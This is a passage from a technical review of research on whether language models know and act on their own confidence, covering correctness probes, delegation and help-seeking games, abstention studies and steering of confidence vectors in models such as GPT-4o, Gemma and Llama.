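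These averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset but less well to other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models appeared to rank the phrases consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So whether that model hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses. A threshold based on its wording in one task may be wrong for another.

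### Whether correctness probes track truth

Probes bypass both the model's wording and its output probabilities, but what they measure is also ambiguous. A model usually rates its right answers as correct and its wrong ones as incorrect, so a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers may have learned to detect the model's rating rather than actual correctness.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where a model's judgement of its answer doesn't match whether the answer is correct. He tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. For each question he sampled eight answers, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. He used only pairs where the model gave "Yes" a probability of either at least 70% for both answers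 or at most 30% for both. He took the activations from the last token of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

The simplest probe direction is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lu computed it on one subject and tested it on the other, using only right answers the model had rejected and wrong answers it had endorsed. A direction that tracks truth should score the rejected right answers higher. In all eight tests it scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87, even though Lu had not used the model's opinions to fit it.

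He then tried to isolate the two influences. Let A, B, C and D be the average activations for answers that are right and endorsed, right and rejected, wrong and endorsed, and wrong and rejected. The directions for correctness and for self-judgment are

t = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2

s = [(A − B) + (C − D)]/2

When applied to the other subject, s separated endorsed from rejected answers in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. But t did worse than chance at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44. It was also below chance in seven of eight tests on new questions from the same subject. Since B − C = t − s, rejected right answers score t·t − t·s higher on t, on average, than endorsed wrong ones. This difference is negative when t overlaps strongly with s, which may explain the below-chance results. Even the direction meant to isolate correctness therefore seems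 to contain a good deal of self-judgment.

Lu tests only cases where the model is confidently wrong about its own answer. If the model judges answers by a fallible internal estimate of their truth, a probe that measures that estimate will be wrong in the same cases, so the results don't show that probes measure something unrelated to truth. They show that such a probe is a poor independent check on a model's judgment, since it tends to fail when that judgment fails. They don't measure how common these cases are.

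### What hidden states add to surface features

A probe can also succeed by detecting something much easier to measure. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave small Qwen3 models 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises, which it did in half of them. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "YES" every time, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

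Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it always favored "YES". Moving the cut-off by a constant fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The smallest model's main failure was therefore a wrong threshold, which an external correction can repair. For the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to about 0.01.

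The probe also succeeded partly because of how plausible the conclusions sounded. It still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, even though nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without them. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness better than the probe did (0.95 against 0.82). The models often failed by writing fragments, which an observer can spot from the text alone.

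Question difficulty is another such shortcut. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. He recorded the activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic questions, before it had stated an answer. A probe on these activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far.

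Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and included in the comparison facts about each question, such as its length and the depth of proof it required. These facts and the token probabilities together reached 0.68, the same as the activations alone. Combining everything gave 0.73, a gain of 0.05 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes difficulty as a factor. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected something beyond the question. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe was also much more successful when the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one, which suggests that it partly detected how soon an answer reached its conclusion. On grade-school mathematics, the probe scored the right answer higher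 in 53% of pairs, too close to chance to show any effect.

Ashuach and colleagues found that, on factual questions, a model's own activations had almost no predictive advantage over another model's in the early layers, but that the advantage grew toward the deeper ones. On one mathematics test, the other model's activations were usually the better predictor. A model therefore has more to gain from using its own state when recalling a fact than when solving a problem whose difficulty anyone can see.

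## Under-use of confidence in delegation games

A confidence signal helps a model only if the model acts on it. Ackerman (September 2025, ICLR 2026) tested whether models do so when they can pass a question to a teammate. He modeled the study on experiments with animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a test they expect to fail. Language models can report theirs, but may just repeat what people in their training text tend to say, so he studied their choices instead.

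### How the Delegate Game works

Ackerman began with a baseline test in which each model answered questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, and from SimpleQA. He also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, for which Claude Opus 4 wrote the wrong options. With these four sets, he could separate the effect of subject from that of format. Average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice sets and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer sets.

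In the game, the prompt opened with a history of 50 other questions from the same set. For each one, the model saw its own baseline answer, but not whether that answer was right. It also saw whether its teammate had been right, but not what the teammate had answered. The teammate was imaginary, so Ackerman could set its accuracy. The model then saw a new question and either answered it or output "T" to delegate it. Its goal was to maximize the number of questions the team got right.

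The model can estimate q, the teammate's chance of being right, from the history, but its confidence c on the new question has to come from the model itself. Ackerman hoped that seeing how someone else fares on such questions would make models rely less on ideas about difficulty they had picked up in training.

He tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Sonnet to GPT-5 without its thinking mode. For each model, he computed the partial correlation between its decisions to answer and a measure of its confidence, using the controls for surface cues described earlier. One control, available only for models that return token probabilities, was the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. The model chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to over 80%, and he averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability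 the model gave each range.

### How closely decisions followed confidence

Many models were more likely to answer questions they had got right in the baseline test, even after these controls. But the partial correlation between answering and baseline correctness did not exceed 0.3 for any model on any question set, and few models showed an effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Neither the subject nor the format made a significant difference.

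Even perfect use of a weak signal would not produce a large correlation, so 0.3 is not as small as it looks. Model C, the imaginary model from the first section, had an AUROC of 0.71, near the top of the real models' range of 0.5 to 0.75. If it answered the five questions it was 80% sure of and delegated the five it was 40% sure of, its decisions would correlate with correctness at only 0.41.

Entropy, the more sensitive proxy for confidence, avoids this problem. On both multiple-choice sets, most of the models that return token probabilities delegated more often when their baseline entropy was high. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

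Ackerman compares this correlation with a possible maximum of 1, but the practical maximum is lower because entropy is continuous and the decision to delegate is binary. Suppose entropy is normally distributed and a model delegates only the highest-entropy questions. The correlation is 0.80 if it delegates half of them and 0.58 if it delegates a tenth. So a correlation of 0.5 might mean moderate use of confidence by a model that delegates often, or nearly full use by one that seldom delegates.

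### Why team scores rarely rose

A model that delegates well should help its team score higher than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this. Its team's score exceeded the better member's solo score by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

Those gains are respectable for a weak signal. If Model C had a teammate who was right 60% of the time, perfect delegation would raise the team's accuracy from 60% to 70%. But Model C should delegate everything to a teammate at 85% and answer everything itself with a teammate at 30%, so neither team could beat its better member. Failing to beat the better member is therefore weak evidence of under-use. Most teams scored well below the better member, which is stronger evidence, because always answering or always delegating, whichever suited the teammate, would have matched the better member's accuracy.

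An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, counts a model as successful if it was more accurate on the questions it chose to answer than on the whole set in the baseline test. Eight of 11 models succeeded on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same and also delegated too often.

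The format accounts for part of this. A model that guesses on a four-option question has at least a 25% chance of being right, but a guess at a short factual answer is almost always wrong. When the interim report instead correlates decisions with baseline correctness, the difference between the sets mostly disappears. The models were therefore about as good at telling which facts they knew as which science questions they could answer. Their thresholds and the consistency of their answers differed between the sets.

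### Surface cues that pointed the wrong way

Ackerman also tested which features of a question predicted delegation. Across all models and question sets, nearly 30% of the significant predictors were associated with higher baseline accuracy. In these cases, the models were more likely to delegate the kind of question they were better at. The tendency to delegate numeric questions, mentioned earlier, is one example.

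Together, the surface cues and the model's estimate of how educated people would do often predicted delegation at least as well as confidence did. This comparison may overstate how well the cues predict delegation, because a group of predictors can fit the data partly by chance. Over 500 questions, 15 irrelevant predictors would typically reach a combined correlation of about 0.17. But chance can't easily explain why significant cues so often pointed the wrong way. A model that judged its own chances well would have no reason to give those cues any weight.

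### Reluctance to delegate

Ackerman suggests that post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may have made some models reluctant to delegate. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they were using its record, but some delegated very little even when that record was perfect.

He measured this answering bias with the regret score described earlier. For models without token probabilities he used a simpler score:

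bias = A × q − D × (1 − q)

Here A is the share of questions the model got wrong in the baseline test but chose to answer itself, and D is the share it got right but delegated. If A is 20%, D is 10% and the teammate is right 80% of the time, the bias is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.14. As Ackerman notes, this score also depends on calibration. A model that wrongly believes it knows an answer gets the same score as one that has doubts but answers anyway.

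He tested four OpenAI models on both subjects and in both formats, and all but one combination showed a significant bias toward answering. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain why it did poorly in the game. Grok 3 was biased toward delegating. In one case it delegated a question to a teammate who had got 5 of 50 right, but said it would have answered "Fenerbahçe Grundig". It had given the same answer in the baseline test, with an average token probability of 0.62.

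The interim report found much the same biases in a version of the game with no teammate, where models could pass, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to be the cause.

It is less clear whether models from the same provider share such a bias. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then asked it to act on its prediction or refer the case to a person. They used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would refer half its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, although both are OpenAI models from the same generation. Neither size nor model family predicted the thresholds.

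Reluctance to delegate also depends on the task. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) offered nine open-weight reasoning models a free expert and told them that it always returned a correct answer, so the best policy was to delegate every question. The models still answered 64% to 96% of the questions themselves when the prompt included passages containing the answer. On yes/no questions without such passages, most models answered between 19% and 44% themselves.

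### Answers that change between test and game

Another of Ackerman's explanations is that a model's confidence differs between the game and the baseline test. When models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models changed their answers more often. Nothing in the game gave them a reason to change, so the extra text in the prompt probably acted as noise.

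A model's confidence, like its answer, can change between the baseline test and the game. A model might delegate a question because its confidence is low in the game, even if it was high in the baseline test, and the analysis would then count this as ignoring its confidence. Ackerman repeated the analysis without the questions on which answers changed. Newer models still did better than older ones, but by a smaller margin. This check is only partial, because a model's confidence can shift without changing its answer, and because models gave no answer to the questions they delegated, so a changed answer could not be detected on those questions.

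### Not knowing how to use the signal

Ackerman also considers that a model may have a usable signal but fail to use it properly. His example is Claude Opus 4.1, which explained its decisions when the prompt didn't restrict it to a single letter. It tracked the teammate's record fairly well, putting it at 36% or 38% when it was 40%. But it made up its own record, which the prompt didn't contain, giving it in different responses as 11 of the 50 questions right, 32 right, or 32 wrong. In one response it delegated because a question required very specific knowledge, and in another it gave the same reason but answered the question itself.

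He takes these contradictions as evidence that no real internal signal was guiding Opus, though he acknowledges that the signal may just have been poor. The contradictions are weak evidence for either explanation, because a model's written explanation may not describe what produced its decision.

Saxena and Upadhyay tested the link between confidence and action directly. They let a model reason about a question, stopped it just before it finished, and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and chose whether to answer or call a tool. In the nine open-weight models, the delegation rate was typically 20.6 percentage points higher after the sentence expressing doubt. For two larger models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

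These models can therefore act on doubt when it appears in their reasoning, but they were much worse at rejecting misplaced doubt. The sentence was inserted regardless of whether the model could solve the problem, so a model that knew its own abilities should have resisted it whenever it was wrong. Typically, only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, 2 points more than if it had changed decisions at random. Without any inserted sentence, the models delegated slightly more often on problems they couldn't solve, typically by 5.6 points. The models thus seem to have more trouble matching their doubt to their competence than acting on that doubt.

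### Controls on the game's design

Ackerman compared the game with simpler methods that asked models how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, these ratings were more closely related to surface cues, and less closely to entropy, than the game decisions were. The models' game decisions therefore reflected their token-probability confidence better than their stated confidence did.

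He also ran a Pass Game with no teammate, in which the model could either pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. The results were broadly similar, but passing depended more than delegating did on the estimate of how educated people would do (a difference in AUROC of 0.07). Delegating seemed more closely tied to entropy than passing did, though that difference (0.036) could be due to chance. Including a teammate therefore seems to have reduced the reliance on apparent difficulty without removing it.

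A more serious concern is that the link between entropy and delegation might be mechanical, with uncertainty about the answer leading to delegation without the model assessing that uncertainty. In the multiple-choice game, "T" competes with the letters A to D for the same output token. Suppose "T" gets 30% of the probability. If B gets 65%, the model answers B. If the four options get 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the model outputs "T", even though it is no more inclined to delegate than before.

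To rule this out, Ackerman had some of the more successful models first output only a decision to answer or delegate. If they chose to answer, he showed them the question again. Entropy still generally predicted the decision, but less strongly. The link may have weakened because part of the original effect was mechanical or, as he suggests, because the awkward instructions confused the models.

### What entropy can and cannot stand in for

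A model can't read its own entropy while it decides, because only its last layer produces the token probabilities. At most, the decision depends on an earlier signal that also shapes those probabilities. Ackerman's correlations are consistent with such a signal but don't show that it causes the decision. Experiments that alter a model's activations, which researchers have done for abstention, are better evidence of a cause.

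A confidence-based policy also needs the probability that the model's top answer is correct, rather than the entropy. Suppose a calibrated model gives two options 50% each on one question, and on another gives one option 81% and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Entropy is about 1 bit in both cases. With a teammate who is right 65% of the time, the model should delegate the first question and answer the second. A model that followed the correct rule could therefore look inconsistent when judged by entropy.

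A link with entropy also does not show that a model is using knowledge specific to itself. Its entropy may be high because the question is hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six sets. On factual questions, their replies largely followed one shared scale of difficulty, with a different threshold for each model. In six of seven comparisons, the average reply of all the models predicted a given model's success better than 20 replies from that model did.

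Ackerman's control for how educated people would do may miss this shared scale, since questions that are hard for people may not be hard for language models. A stricter control would use other models' entropy on the same question. If a model's own entropy still predicted its decisions, that would be stronger evidence that the model was using its own state. Moran and Whiting's result doesn't settle this, because it concerns stated confidence, which may be less specific to each model than token probabilities.

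Models that reason before answering do worse on this measure, but their final probabilities vary too little for the result to be very informative. Entropy is also hard to define for short answers, so the entropy evidence covers only two of the four question sets.

### Anticipating an answer

Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether a model can predict what it would answer, which is different from knowing whether it can answer. He showed the model a question from the baseline test, said that its earlier answer was wrong and told it to choose a different one, without showing it that answer. A model that could predict its own answer would avoid repeating it. Since any new prompt changes some answers, he compared the results with a version that said the earlier response "was lost in transmission".

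Many recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. Random guessing, choosing an implausible option or adding noise could also produce such changes. Among the models that return token probabilities, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

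The models that did well here were not the ones that did well at delegation, so Ackerman concludes that the two skills are separate. For example, when Grok 3 delegated short-answer questions, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, which often matched its baseline answer. Yet on the same question sets, it did not change its answer more often when told that the answer was wrong.

### Weighing confidence against the value of help

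To delegate well, a model must also compare its confidence with what help is worth. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by telling them in the prompt how accurate the expert was and the score penalty for asking. The study gave 2,291 multiple-choice questions to seven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off.

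All seven asked for help more often when they were less confident. When there was no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about. This link may be partly mechanical, as in the Delegate Game, because the researchers counted a request whenever the token for asking was more probable than any single answer option.

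The expert's accuracy, by contrast, hardly affected how often the models asked for help. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Instead, the change ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Nearly all the models Ackerman tested did respond to their teammate's accuracy. Those models were mostly larger, and they saw a record of 50 graded questions instead of a percentage, so either difference might explain the contrast.

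When the penalty for asking was highest, even a correct answer from the expert scored −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0. Asking could only lose points, however confident the model was, yet the seven models asked between 21% and 94% of the time. You et al. had left out models that almost never asked for free help, which would make over-asking look more common than it is. But in a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked more than half the time at this penalty. A bias toward asking can therefore be as strong as the bias toward answering in the OpenAI models Ackerman tested.

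The seven models could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger, so their errors did not come simply from misreading the numbers. When a prompt gave them their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action on only 59% to 69% of trials, where always answering would score 50%. When it gave them the two expected scores directly, they chose correctly on 83% to nearly 100% of trials. This supports the idea that models can have the information they need and still fail to combine it correctly.

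You and colleagues then let a simple external rule decide for the models. On trivia questions, with the larger model Qwen3-32B as the expert, the rule sent each question to either the model or the expert, whichever had the higher expected score. Eight models scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question this way than with their own choices. But the rule did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its stated confidence on the question. The models had lost points mainly by misjudging when getting help would raise their expected score. Their stated confidence was not informative enough about individual questions to improve the result further, though a better confidence signal might have been.

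## Evidence that confidence drives abstention

To delegate well, a model must judge both its own answer and the help on offer, so it can delegate badly even if it uses its confidence properly. Abstention requires only the judgment about the answer. Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) used abstention to test whether confidence causes a model to withhold an answer. Their results are the best evidence against the view that models decide by rule of thumb, because the team not only correlated confidence with decisions but also steered one model's activations and varied the threshold in the instructions.

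The study covers four models that answered without reasoning first: GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024, and Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B from 2025. All four received the same 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four options. A smaller Gemma model wrote the three wrong options for each question: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For example, "Golden Gate" was an option in a question about who won an engineering award.

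In phase 1, the models had to choose one of four options, and the team used token probabilities to compute each model's confidence in its choice. Phase 2 repeated the questions but added a fifth option, abstaining. In phase 3, the team steered Gemma while it answered 500 of the questions. In phase 4, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

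The team used confidence from phase 1, where the prompt didn't mention abstaining, to predict the later decisions. Confidence measured while a model can abstain already reflects its decision. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence during phase 4 instead, it correlated with abstention at −0.91, and the stated threshold seemed to have almost no influence of its own because it had already changed the probabilities.

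### Abstaining without a stated threshold

In phase 2, GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Kumaran and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict when it abstained. This models the log-odds of abstaining as a weighted sum of predictors, which here were confidence and the controls described earlier for difficulty, ease of retrieval and wording. The weights are per standard deviation, so their sizes can be compared. Confidence had a weight of −0.99, meaning that a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by 63%. The weights for difficulty, retrieval and the strongest of ten wording components were all between 0.10 and 0.11 in size, about a tenth as large.

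Confidence's lead over wording is probably smaller than that. With 1,000 questions, a weight per standard deviation can't have a standard error below 2/√1000, or 0.063, but the published error for the wording component is 0.026, so that weight seems to be on a different scale. Dividing the weight by its standard error gives 4.04 on any scale, which implies a standardized effect of at least 0.26. Confidence would then have at most four times the effect of the strongest wording component.

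Two of the controls were also crude. The search found no text for 320 of the questions, so they all received a retrieval score of zero, and the ten wording components captured only 23% of the variation in the numbers that summarized the questions. Westfall and Yarkoni showed that controlling for a poor measure of a cue leaves much of the cue's influence in place. Still, the difficulty score is harder to dismiss because it came from 20 runs per question, and an unmeasured cue would need a strong influence to produce an effect of 0.99.

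The regression also gives the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The team put this implicit threshold at about 77%. The published weights for the full equation give the same figure, but those for the equation with confidence alone give 56%, so the estimate is rough. GPT-4o became less likely to abstain only gradually as confidence rose, and still had about a 27% chance of abstaining when confidence was 20 points above the threshold.

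Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models after controlling for difficulty. Their implicit thresholds were 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek, although they all received the same prompt.

### What the abstentions gained

Confidence was the best measured predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained, but it left most of the variation in those decisions unexplained. A regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106. This measure is 0 if a predictor is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate, and 1 if it predicts every decision with certainty.

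GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer in phase 2. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy at 63.7%, so declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points.

The study doesn't report what a strict confidence cut-off would have gained, but we can estimate it. Suppose that confidence is normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, with the same spread, and that the two averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

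AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a share p of all answers is right and the model gives only answers above a cut-off t, then

share answered = p × Φ(d − t) + (1 − p) × Φ(−t)

accuracy on those = p × Φ(d − t) / share answered

For GPT-4o, p is 0.637 and the share answered is 43%. Answering only the most confident 43% would give an accuracy of about 94% if the AUROC were 0.90, and about 86% if it were 0.80. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90, but it appears to come from the separate questions they used to fit the temperature. On the 1,000 test questions the AUROC was 0.746, which gives an estimated accuracy of 82%. GPT-4o therefore gained about 5 of a possible 18 points.

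The table repeats the estimate for the other models, using their AUROCs on the test questions.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy on all questions | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy with a strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.70 | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |
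| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |

Each model obtained between 30% and 50% of the gain available from its own confidence signal. Gemma's share is the least certain because the study's supplement is inconsistent about Gemma's accuracy on answered questions. It lists 60.5%, which would mean Gemma obtained the full gain, but it also lists 41.6% of responses as right and 31.2% as wrong, which gives an accuracy of 57.1%.

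These estimates are approximate, since real confidences may not follow a normal distribution. The models' preferred answers also sometimes changed between phases. GPT-4o's preferred option in phase 1 was still its preferred option among the four in only 82% of the phase 2 questions, so phase 1 confidence sometimes refers to a different answer from the one preferred in phase 2.

The phase 2 prompt may explain part of the gap. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and an instruction to abstain if the model saw no clearly correct one. Following this instruction requires judging whether any option is right, whereas phase 1 confidence measures how much better one option looks than the other three. A model that does not recognize the award winner might still rule out three of the names and be confident in the fourth. Given the warning,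 abstaining would then be reasonable despite high phase 1 confidence.

Another part of the gap may come from the models relying on a less accurate signal. Their stated confidence in their phase 1 answers predicted abstention even after the team controlled for token-probability confidence. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence to the regression raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. Yet stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. This fits the later evidence that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit. If whatever produces stated confidence also influences the decision to abstain, abstentions will be less accurate than if they depended on token probabilities alone.

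### Abstaining at a stated threshold

The phase 4 prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above the stated threshold, with no warning about missing answers. For GPT-4o, the threshold and phase 1 confidence had almost equal effects on abstention, with standardized weights of 1.03 and 1.09 in absolute value. The next largest weight was 0.22, for ease of retrieval. Adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241, and then adding difficulty raised it only to 0.242.

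GPT-4o's decisions depended on something specific to each question as well as on the instruction, so general caution at high thresholds can't explain them.

In Gemma, most of the effect came from the instructed threshold, which alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.342. Adding difficulty raised this to 0.355, and adding confidence raised it to 0.374. Gemma followed the threshold more closely than the other models, but which questions it declined depended only a little on its measured confidence.

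The scale in the equation from the section on rules of thumb measures the weight of confidence relative to the threshold. It would be 1 for a model that followed the instruction perfectly. It was 0.66 for Gemma, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 1.49 for Qwen, and the weights published for GPT-4o give 1.8.

DeepSeek's nearly perfect scale doesn't mean it followed the instruction well. It weighed confidence against the threshold in the right proportion, but much other variation also affected its decisions. They changed so gradually with the threshold that its full equation had a pseudo-R² of only 0.136, compared with Gemma's 0.374.

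The accuracy results suggest the same weakness in GPT-4o. Its accuracy on answered questions rose by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10 points of threshold, or 11 points over the entire range. A calibrated model that followed a 90% threshold would get at least 90% of its answers right. The warning was absent here, so it can't fully explain why GPT-4o gained so little accuracy from abstaining.

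Some of the evidence also depends on which models and prompts the team kept. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the phase 2 questions. Gemma had mostly ignored the threshold under the original phase 4 prompt, so they chose a paraphrase of the prompt that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. These choices favor combinations of model and prompt in which abstention is common, though they don't guarantee that confidence will predict abstention. The study therefore shows that confidence can guide abstention in such cases, but it provides less evidence about how often models abstain when they should.

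### Steering Gemma's confidence

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations in phase 3. They first gave it other questions with the phase 2 prompt and computed each question's margin, which is the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining. They then selected 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions that Gemma had answered correctly, balanced by option number. They subtracted the low-margin group's average activations from the high-margin group's to get the high-confidence vector, and reversed that vector to get the low-confidence one.

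The team then added one of these vectors to Gemma's activations at a single layer while it answered the 500 test questions. They set the vector's size to 3% of the activations' usual size as a baseline and varied it from 1.5% to 6%. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. At the highest strength, the low-confidence vector raised this to 66.5% and the high-confidence vector lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over the layers where steering worked best.

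So the vector contains something that strongly affects abstention. Whether that is confidence is less clear. The team tried to answer this with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an intervention among the routes it might take. They considered two:

- **Confidence:** steering changes how probable the options are relative to abstaining.
- **Policy:** steering changes how likely Gemma is to abstain at a given level of confidence.

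For each route, the team multiplied the effect of steering on the intermediate quantity by the effect of that quantity on abstention. One unit of steering toward high confidence raised the net shift in probability by 0.11, and each unit of that shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15, for a product of about −0.55. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so the team attributed 67.1% of it to confidence and, by the same calculation, 26.2% to policy. The remaining direct effect was −0.32, or 39% of the total. These percentages sum to more than 100% because effects on log-odds don't add up exactly.

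The larger problem is how the team measured the confidence route. Their measure was

net shift = change in the probability of the best option − change in the probability of "5"

where "5" is the token for abstaining. Gemma outputs whichever token is most probable, so it abstains exactly when "5" beats the best option. The net shift is therefore the change in the very margin that determines the decision, and almost anything that makes Gemma abstain less will appear to work through it.

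Suppose that on some question Gemma gives its best option 40%, the other three 10% each, and the abstention option, "5", the remaining 30%. Suppose also that a vector makes Gemma less likely to abstain without changing how it judges the options, halving the odds of "5" against each of them. The best option rises to 47% and "5" falls to 18%. The best option still has 57% of the probability that the four options share, so Gemma is no more confident in its choice. Yet the analysis would count the net shift of about 0.19 toward answering as a change in confidence.

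This arithmetic also weakens a second piece of evidence. Across questions, the change in the best option's probability correlated at −0.89 with the change in the probability of "5". The team interprets this as a coordinated shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, but the five probabilities must sum to 1, so when one falls the others tend to rise. The best option's share of the probability among the four real options would be more informative, since it leaves out "5".

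The vector raises a similar doubt because it probably reflects both Gemma's confidence in its answer and how close Gemma came to abstaining. The two groups differed in both respects. In the high-margin group, the best option had an average probability of 64% and abstaining had 12%, compared with 29% and 27% in the low-margin group. The team built the vector from phase 2 to capture confidence in the setting where Gemma uses it, but this gives up the advantage of phase 1, where abstention could not affect the measurement.

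In its favor, the contrast used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate answers from abstentions or right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran also answers part of the objection in his follow-up, where vectors for Gemma 4 came from activations recorded before any mention of abstaining and still affected its decisions. However, he found a strong trace of the later decision in such activations, so a vector could still mostly carry an inclination to commit to an answer.

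The study also does not report steering with a random vector of the same size, a common check that the effect depends on the direction. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes this check for a Qwen model that had to draw its answer from one of two documents. Steering along the direction for that choice raised the use of the second document from 51.5% to 74.7% or lowered it to 32.2%, depending on the sign, while a matched random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. A random vector would probably not move Gemma's abstention rate by 60 points either. A vector for reluctance to abstain would be a more demanding comparison.

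### Uncertainty directions in Llama

A direction found in a task where abstaining isn't an option is less likely to be just an inclination to abstain if it also affects decisions in other tasks. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* applies this idea to a newer relative of the Llama model that Kumaran and colleagues left out. The study looked for directions in Llama's activations that track the uncertainty in its answer logits as it answers multiple-choice factual questions, then tested whether the same directions are involved when Llama states its confidence or decides whether to delegate.

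The directions carried over to other datasets and to both of these tasks, and steering along them changed how often Llama delegated. A rule of thumb tied to the wording of one task would not easily explain this. The directions might still track a general property such as how obscure a question is, which also carries over between tasks.

Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects than adding to them. The study concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary. Llama may have other representations of uncertainty that also influence delegation, or much of its decision may normally depend on something else. Steering experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they show what a model does when a signal is artificially strong, not how much it relies on the signal at its usual strength. The same limit applies to the 60-point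 swing in Gemma.

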